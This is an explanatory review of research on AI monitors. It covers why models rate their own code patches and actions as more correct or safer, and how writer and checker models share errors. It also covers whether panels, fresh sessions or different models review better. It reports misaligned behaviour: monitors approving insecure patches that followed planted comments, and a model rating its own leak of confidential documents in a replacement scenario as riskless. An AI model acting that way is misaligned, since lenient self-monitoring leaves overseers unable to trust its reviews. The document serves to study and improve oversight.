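The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that a correct repair must pass. In one task, models rated how correct a patch was on a ten-point scale, and the tests showed whether it was actually correct. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. The other coding task was the opening example's security test with planted comments.

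The computer-use tasks were text simulations. One set had 200 fixed scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails and the rest a mix of fake malware warnings, technical-support scams and genuine system notices. In another, an AI assistant with access to a company's email faced replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives their number as ten but lists eleven names.

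### What happened to the ratings

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well ratings separate good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

Suppose a model in a fresh context rates two working patches 9 and 7, and two broken ones 5 and 2. Both working patches are rated higher than both broken ones, so the AUROC is 1. In the session where it wrote the patches, the model rates the working ones 10 and 8, and the broken ones 9 and 3. The broken patch rated 9 is now above the working patch rated 8, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 0.75. If all four ratings had risen by one point, it would have stayed at 1. AUROC therefore falls only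 when bad work gains more than good work. A developer who approves everything rated 6 or higher would approve no broken patches in the fresh context and one in the original session.

On code correctness, the on-policy AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. This means that the share of pairs of passing and failing patches ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 100 in a fresh context to about 8 in 100 in the previous-turn version and 11 in 100 in the same-turn version. Ratings rose more for patches that failed the tests than for patches that passed.

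The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to the caption of the matching chart, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches for the off-policy comparison. If the caption is right, the on-policy and off-policy figures come from different judges, and some of the gap between them could reflect differences in the judges' skill. The fall from 0.99 is more reliable because, on either account, it compares one model's ratings of its own patches in different positions. The model could also recognise most of the faults, since it did so in a fresh context.

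Approval decisions also shifted. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment when the conversation presented the patch as the monitor's own. Approval of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn version, while the AUROC for correctness fell most in the same-turn version, so neither version was consistently worse.

The largest individual shifts came in the computer-use tasks. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop paper, reported that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged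 it in isolation. The later study may exaggerate the shifts because the researchers left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, and models may have judged the action most severely in those cases.

Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but some did not show it in every setting. It was weakest on questions and essays. When the researchers presented fixed essays on ethical dilemmas as the model's own, only three of the ten models in the results rated them less harmful on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful, while Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harmful.

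Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger hidden reasoning budget had no consistent effect on its bias in the code-risk task. Where longer reasoning did seem to help, the researchers suspect it made the work look less like something the model had just written.

### Why fixed examples can hide the bias

In the off-policy tests of code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn versions. A developer who tested a monitor on stored patches would therefore see no harm in asking for the rating as a follow-up question, and might choose an approval threshold from those results. Once the monitor began rating its own patches, bad patches would score higher than they had in the test, and more would pass.

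The same comparison rules out the simpler explanation that the follow-up wording alone raised the scores. If it had, the scores would have risen for every patch, but the increase often disappeared when another model had written the patch.

Fixed examples don't always miss the bias. The 200 computer-use scenarios were all off-policy, and ratings still shifted.

Readers of *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, the researchers' LessWrong post about the study, asked whether monitors also favour their own work in a fresh context. The researchers replied with average scores for each pairing of writer and rater, which showed little sign of this. These averages seem to conflict with GPT-5's high approval rate for its own failed programs in the checklist study by Pombal and colleagues, but an average over all patches can hide leniency towards the few that fail. One reader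 noted that almost every other model rated GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, and wondered how meaningful the ratings were. Such ratings are hard to reconcile with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.99, so the size of the fall in AUROC may not be the same for other code.

Khullar and colleagues note that their prompts and datasets were simple. A real coding agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone asks it to review the result, and its software may replace the early part of the conversation with a summary. The study tested neither condition. It also had few cases in which a model had chosen a seriously harmful action without being led into it.

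### Does it matter if a model is told the work is its own?

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written an insecure patch made little difference to its ratings. The averages usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to no one. The large shifts came when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it.

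Labels do matter somewhat. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a shared list of 200. No model had written any of the text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale compared with the label "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges' scores moved in the same direction.

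The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Half a point out of ten is 5% of the scale, and the shifts Chae and colleagues measured are about 5% to 10% of their scale. A label can also sway a judge more easily on story ideas, which are a matter of taste, than on a security hole.

Models can give extra weight to an argument labeled as their own, even when it contradicts their current answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers showed each of seven models an argument against its current answer. When they added that the model had produced the argument itself in an earlier session, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average, and the rate rose for all seven.

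### Accepting a correction from someone else

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models resist corrections to their own work, which they should do if they were simply protective of it. The researchers gave models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. They kept drafts that broke a rule, and for each chose one small edit that the program confirmed would fix the fault without breaking another rule.

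The model that had written the draft then decided, in its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither knew that a program had approved the edit. Over 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive value would have meant that writers resisted corrections more.

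The outsiders make this figure hard to interpret, because they differed from the writers in both conversation and model:

| Writer | Drafts | Writer rejects | Outsiders reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The writers behaved almost identically, so nearly all the variation came from the outsiders, some of whom may have been fussy about everyone's edits. A stricter set of outsiders could hide a real reluctance among the writers. A better comparison would also show each draft to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it. Guey and Bougault say they could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points with their sample. They used mid-range models because the strongest ones rarely break such simple rules.

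They also asked for reasons. In 38 of 39 rejections, the stated reason was that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, as when an added name spoiled a limerick's rhyme. A preference for the original was given as the reason only once. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, though, and GPT-4o-mini, which sorted them, was one of the four writers.

Accepting a proven fix is also a different task from rating the risk of one's own patch. A model that rates its patch has to look for faults and report them, so it can be lenient just by finding nothing wrong. A model that receives an edit already has a suggested change from someone else, and has to reject it to protect its draft.

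Models often defer to users. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions, then presented a rival answer either as a user's reply or side by side with the model's own answer for judgment. Seven of eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came from the user. Llama 3.3 70B did so 86.0% of the time in conversation and 56.5% side by side. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 37.6% and 46.1%. A tendency to defer could therefore offset some of a model's bias toward the draft, and the rejection rate would not reveal either effect.

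### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In one example, which asked about 1 + 1, a model corrected "The answer is 3" when it appeared in the user's message but did not correct it in its own reply.

Tsui calls the gap a self-correction blind spot. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, the blind spot is 65%:

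1 − (28% ÷ 80%) = 65%

Models can fail to correct a mistake in their own output even when they can correct the same mistake in a user's message, so they do not lack the knowledge. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

This figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use, because Tsui inserted the errors. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when these were presented as someone else's. They may have been unable to recognise many of the rest wherever they appeared. Tsui also didn't ask the models to check their work, so a model that continued past an error had not approved it.

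In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only about 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the error without an audit.

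Repetition alone did not explain the increase. With Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, while moving the claim to a memory block raised the rate from 16.7% to 70.0%. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help.

The final answers barely improved, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. That may be harmless when someone wants only the answer, but it is a failure in a checker, whose job is to report the mistake.

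Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but extra reasoning did not reliably help in the study by Khullar and colleagues. Training may explain part of the difference. Tsui found that ordinary training examples contain almost no self-corrections, while examples from reasoning models contain many. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Practice at catching mistakes while working on a problem may not help a model judge finished work.

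### What reconciles the results?

Models tend to stand by an answer when they can see that they gave it, but they also give way easily when someone challenges it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both tendencies in one experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer with the first answer either visible or hidden. Sometimes they also added advice that supposedly came from another model.

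Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. It never changed its answer when it could see its first choice and received no advice. Yet contrary advice lowered its confidence 2 to 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Even with its first choice visible, Gemma switched in 39.2% of the cases where the advice contradicted that choice.

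This pattern fits the conflicting results. A request to rate a finished patch doesn't challenge the model's earlier commitment, so the model gives a higher rating. A proposed edit does challenge that commitment, and the model tends to accept it. The model also treats a mistake in a user's message as something to answer, but treats the same mistake in its own reply as text to continue from. This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would ask one model to rate its own faulty patch in some conversations and to accept a proven fix for that patch in others.

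*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides some evidence of how the commitment might work inside a model. Armstrong put a "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how this changed its answer to a different question about chess. In all 22 models tested, removing one pattern of internal activity left at most 17% of the effect. The models had not chosen the first answer themselves, so its place in the conversation was enough to produce the effect. However, the effect did not always favour consistency. In one small Qwen model, changing only the opening instructions reversed how the model used this pattern.

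## Do the writer and the checker miss the same errors?

Writers and checkers often miss the same errors, even when they are different models from different companies. So even a checker with no bias toward the writer can approve much of the writer's bad work, as in the earlier example of division in Python 3.

### How much gets past both

Suppose a writer tests its own changes before handing them over, and a checker then reviews them. Each misses a share m of the bad changes. The correlation r measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 when a miss by one gives no hint about the other, and 1 when both miss exactly the same changes. The share that both miss is:

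m² + r × m(1 − m)

With 100 bad changes and m = 0.2, either check alone lets 20 through. If the checks are independent, 4 get past both. At r = 0.5, 12 do:

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

At r = 1, all 20 get through and the second check adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general version for checks with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

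p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In this version, a weak checker can be as useful as a strong one if it fails differently. If a checker that misses half of all bad changes but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the writer replaces the one in the r = 0.5 example, 12 bad changes again get past both. The formula leaves out false alarms, which a weaker checker may raise more often.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

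Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on Stanford's leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

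A shared developer or base architecture explains only part of why models make the same errors. On the Hugging Face questions, models agreed 6.6 points more often if they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On Stanford's questions, models with the same developer agreed 2.2 points more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

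Random choice is too low a standard, though, because some questions are hard for every model and some wrong options are especially tempting. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, used other models' answers to estimate both effects and still found statistically significant excess agreement on errors among 18 models from six families. Judges also tended to approve too much work by the models whose errors most resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a separate set of questions.

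The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If two models miss a fault because it is hard to see, a third will probably miss it too, but if they miss it because of similar training, a model with different training might catch it. Researchers often can't tell which applies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. It lists overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and shared training among the possible causes, but its data could not separate them.

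### Do judges prefer models that resemble them?

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

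similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favor different options still count as similar.

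They then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

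Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared errors could produce the same pattern without any preference. Kim and colleagues show how by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This "judge" never saw the other models' work, so it couldn't favour any of them. It still overrated models weaker than itself, especially those related to it, because a wrong answer earned a mark whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

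### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked AI judges to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.20. Using leading models from different companies made little difference, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

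Two models whose errors are more correlated can still share fewer errors in total. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives about 5 pairs in 100 that two leading models both get wrong, compared with about 16 for two of the small models. But the second leading model repeats about 60% of the first one's errors, while the second small model repeats about 47%. As models improve, a second opinion therefore removes a smaller share of the errors, even though fewer remain.

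Code provides some evidence against the trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Failures in stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models. However, several programs by the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests, particularly those with unusual inputs such as the largest allowed value. Most of these models were older or smaller than the leading ones that Hossain and colleagues tested, so the trend among leading models may differ for code too.

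### Does reading a model's activations help?

A checker can also use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true claims from false ones using those numbers. Two models might give the same wrong answer while their activations differ. If so, checking with probes would be more independent than checking with written answers.

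Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. They gave pairs of models the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. To compare written answers with probes fairly, they set the written-answer method to accept as many claims as the probes did.

| | Expected if errors were independent | Added by correlation | False claims both accept |
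|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those of written answers, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.25.

Choosing models from different families helped less than the correlations suggest. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

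Such a test normally needs an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure some shared errors without one. They gave models opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The method misses the error when both models accept only the false claim, since this looks the same as agreeing on the truth. Depending on the dataset, it caught 30% to 78% of shared errors in written answers.

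### What happens with open-ended work?

Most of these measurements use multiple-choice questions or fixed claims, which differ from the code or essays a checker reviews. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on graduate-level science questions in two forms. When the models chose from options, there was almost never a question that all of them got wrong, but when they had to write their own answers, there were some questions that all of them got wrong. With only a few options, at least one of 67 models is likely to guess the right one, which can hide a blind spot they all share.

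Models' errors are also highly correlated in forecasting, where there are no multiple-choice options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

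Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers worked separately on the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents. They ran 48 programs through a million tests, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with 115 expected by chance. One common mistake occurred when programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

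Combining programs still helped. When three programs voted on each result, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a trio could outvote. The worst trios still failed 419 tests, because at least two of their programs were wrong on the same test.

These studies show that writers share errors, but a model might still catch a mistake in review that it would make when writing. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers by all six in a fresh context, without knowing who had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each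 model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepts half of comparable errors by others would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Shared errors would explain much of the leniency even if the models had no preference for their own work. A narrower question worked better, in which the model identified a visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong approvals but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

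Skill at a task doesn't solve the problem either. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to approve those from other families. This may be because a strong model's few remaining errors are harder for any checker to spot, but that would not explain why approvals also rose when models from different families were more similar.

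### How much does a panel of checkers add?

A developer can ask several models to vote, but correlated errors make their votes worth less than the same number of independent ones. For n checkers with an average error correlation of r, researchers estimate:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes counted as about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous votes may be more reliable on clearer questions.

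A panel from one model family adds the least. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a panel with a correlation of 0.53 never reaches two effective votes, however many checkers the developer adds, and one with 0.34 never reaches three. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat every individual judge, unlike Kohli's, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

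Mixing strong and weak models can add more independence than mixing companies. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, because the weaker models in the mixed panel could outvote correct answers from these three. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher than the three, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

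A panel that approves code can let any member block a change instead of following the majority. A bad change then gets through only if every member misses it, so a weaker checker can help by catching errors that a stronger one misses, without having to outvote it. But the panel will also block more good changes by mistake.

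## Does a fresh session or a different model check better?

A different model can add more to a review than a fresh session of the same model, but only if it is a good reviewer. A fresh session is easy to start and removes the history that can make a model overrate its own work. However, the model has the same knowledge and finds mostly the same errors.

### What a fresh session changes

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Tae-Eun Song compared ten ways of reviewing the same 30 pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Separate Claude sessions then planted five errors in each piece, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, for a total of 150. Claude reviewed the work in several ways, and three outside models also reviewed it. Each kind of review ran three times on every piece, for a total of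 900 sessions.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. A reported problem counts as correct if it matches a planted error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A reviewer that reports ten problems, three of which match the five planted errors, has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 40%. These are the averages over all sessions that Song kept:

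| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second review | yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, fresh session | yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
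| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

The fresh session that saw only the work scored 1.5 points higher than the same-session review, which is not a significant difference. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed a clear advantage for fresh Claude sessions. That claim rested on the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same-session review 25.7%. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

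Song later excluded the third same-session run. In that run, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the model. Keeping the run, which scored only 19.4%, would have made the fresh session's advantage significant. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to the outside models, which made less difference. No raw output survives for any of the Claude reviews, so nobody can check the remaining runs either.

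The planted errors may also have led Song's experiment to understate the benefit of a fresh session. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's ratings of code correctness were distorted only when it judged patches it had really written. In Song's experiment, Claude had written the originals but had not made the 150 errors in the conversation where it reviewed them. The small difference is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats mistakes it has just made.

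### Does a second look help?

Only the second review in the same session scored significantly worse than the fresh session. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the prompt asked Claude to concentrate on parts it had not criticised before. The second list may have scored badly partly because it left out errors Claude had already reported.

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested repeated review across fresh sessions. One session reviewed the work and asked questions, another answered them, and a third reviewed the work again with the answers. The average number of planted errors found rose from 2.64 to 3.03 out of five, but false alarms rose 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47, and F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. (These scores are higher than those in the table because Song had improved the software that matched findings to errors.) *When Does a Second Model Help?* later described this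 as a rise in false alarms with no gain in recall, but the original figures show recall rising from 52.9% to 60.7%.

A second review that started from scratch did worst, with an F1 of 26.3%. This is partly because the scoring penalized repeated findings, and two independent reviews naturally repeat each other. But false alarms also rose to 9.70 per piece of work. Song suggests that a model asked to review again will invent problems once it has reported the obvious ones. Whether the extra errors found justify a second round depends on how much trouble false alarms cause. With the questions and answers, the second round found about one new error for every nine new false alarms.

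### What a different model adds

GPT-5.4 scored highest in the table, but its lead over a fresh Claude session was not significant. The more useful result concerns which errors each model found. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, also shown only the work, found 64. They found 35 of the same ones, so together they found 85:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7% of 150

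Two fresh Claude sessions together found only 64 errors, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference from the mixed pair was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work where no call failed, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

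The overlap between reviews suggests that changing the model still mattered. Overlap is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number either found. It averaged 52.2% between two fresh Claude sessions and 59.9% between a fresh session and a same-session review, so removing the history did not noticeably change what Claude found. A fresh Claude session had an overlap of 46.1% with GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's figure may be low partly because a reviewer that finds few errors will have a low overlap with others.

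The two models were still far from independent. If they had been, Claude and GPT-5.4 would together have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%. The 56.7% is also the best of the mixed-model results, which were as low as 44.7% depending on the runs chosen.

Which reviewer scored higher depended on the kind of work. On code, a fresh Claude session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%. On tutorials, all six kinds of outside review beat all four kinds of Claude review, and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% to the fresh Claude session's 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Outside models also raised false alarms, and about one in eleven of these came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Often the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist.

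Song looked for the same benefit in an older dataset where GPT-4 and Llama 2 had made real errors in their answers. One review by the model that wrote the answers and one by Claude 3 Opus together found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the original model, a difference that was not significant.

### Every pairing of writer and reviewer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether it matters which model writes code and which reviews it. They used two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on 116 programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The reviewer received the problem and the draft in a separate call, could not run code, and returned a finished program, either the draft unchanged or its own version.

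| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4% | | | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Codex | none | 71.6% | | | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

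Codex and Claude both significantly improved Codex's drafts by reviewing them. Most of that improvement did not need a different model, since Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing itself and Claude added only 5.2 more. Codex significantly worsened Claude's drafts and was a worse reviewer of them than Claude itself.

Codex fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did, which suggests that an outside view is not enough to reveal a writer's blind spots. Each reviewer fixed three of the ten problems Claude had failed. But Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, while Claude broke 3. In one case, Codex replaced a working method of finding medians with a new one that failed the tests.

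The reviewers could do that damage because they rewrote the code. A reviewer that can only comment or block cannot break a program directly, so the 8.6-point loss is weak evidence that Codex would judge Claude's work poorly. The fixes also need careful interpretation, because in one of them Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading Codex's program. Xiang and colleagues do not report how many fixes were of this kind.

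Each extra working program cost about $1.40 with review by Claude and about $0.95 with self-review by Codex. But a developer who could use either model would have done better to let Claude write the program alone, which gave a higher pass rate than Codex with a Claude review at about half the cost.

### Independence or skill?

Claude was the stronger programmer, so its success as a reviewer could come from skill, from being a different model or from both. One way to separate these explanations is to keep the model fixed and change only the session, as Qiu and Gill (2026) did in *Adversarial Review* with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 contest problems. The model solved 77% of them whether it had no review, criticised its own code in the same session or had its code reviewed in a separate call. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%.

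Another way is to compare reviewers of equal skill. In an example from Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed answers by Haiku 5.5, which had got 786 right, and could replace them. The result follows from a simple sum:

correct after review = correct before + errors repaired − correct answers spoiled

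GPT-5.4 mini: 786 + 93 − 66 = 813

Haiku 4.5: 786 + 98 − 122 = 762

GPT-5.4 mini improved the answers and Haiku 4.5 made them worse, although they had identical test scores. Haiku 4.5, which is from the same family as the writer, repaired slightly more errors than GPT-5.4 mini but changed too many correct answers, so leniency does not explain its worse result. One example cannot show that the family relationship caused this, but it does show that a model's own test score is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer. Across many such choices on new questions, picking a reviewer by checking a sample of its reviews gave answers 2.94 points more accurate than picking by test score. On a set of numerical reports, the choice of method made no difference.

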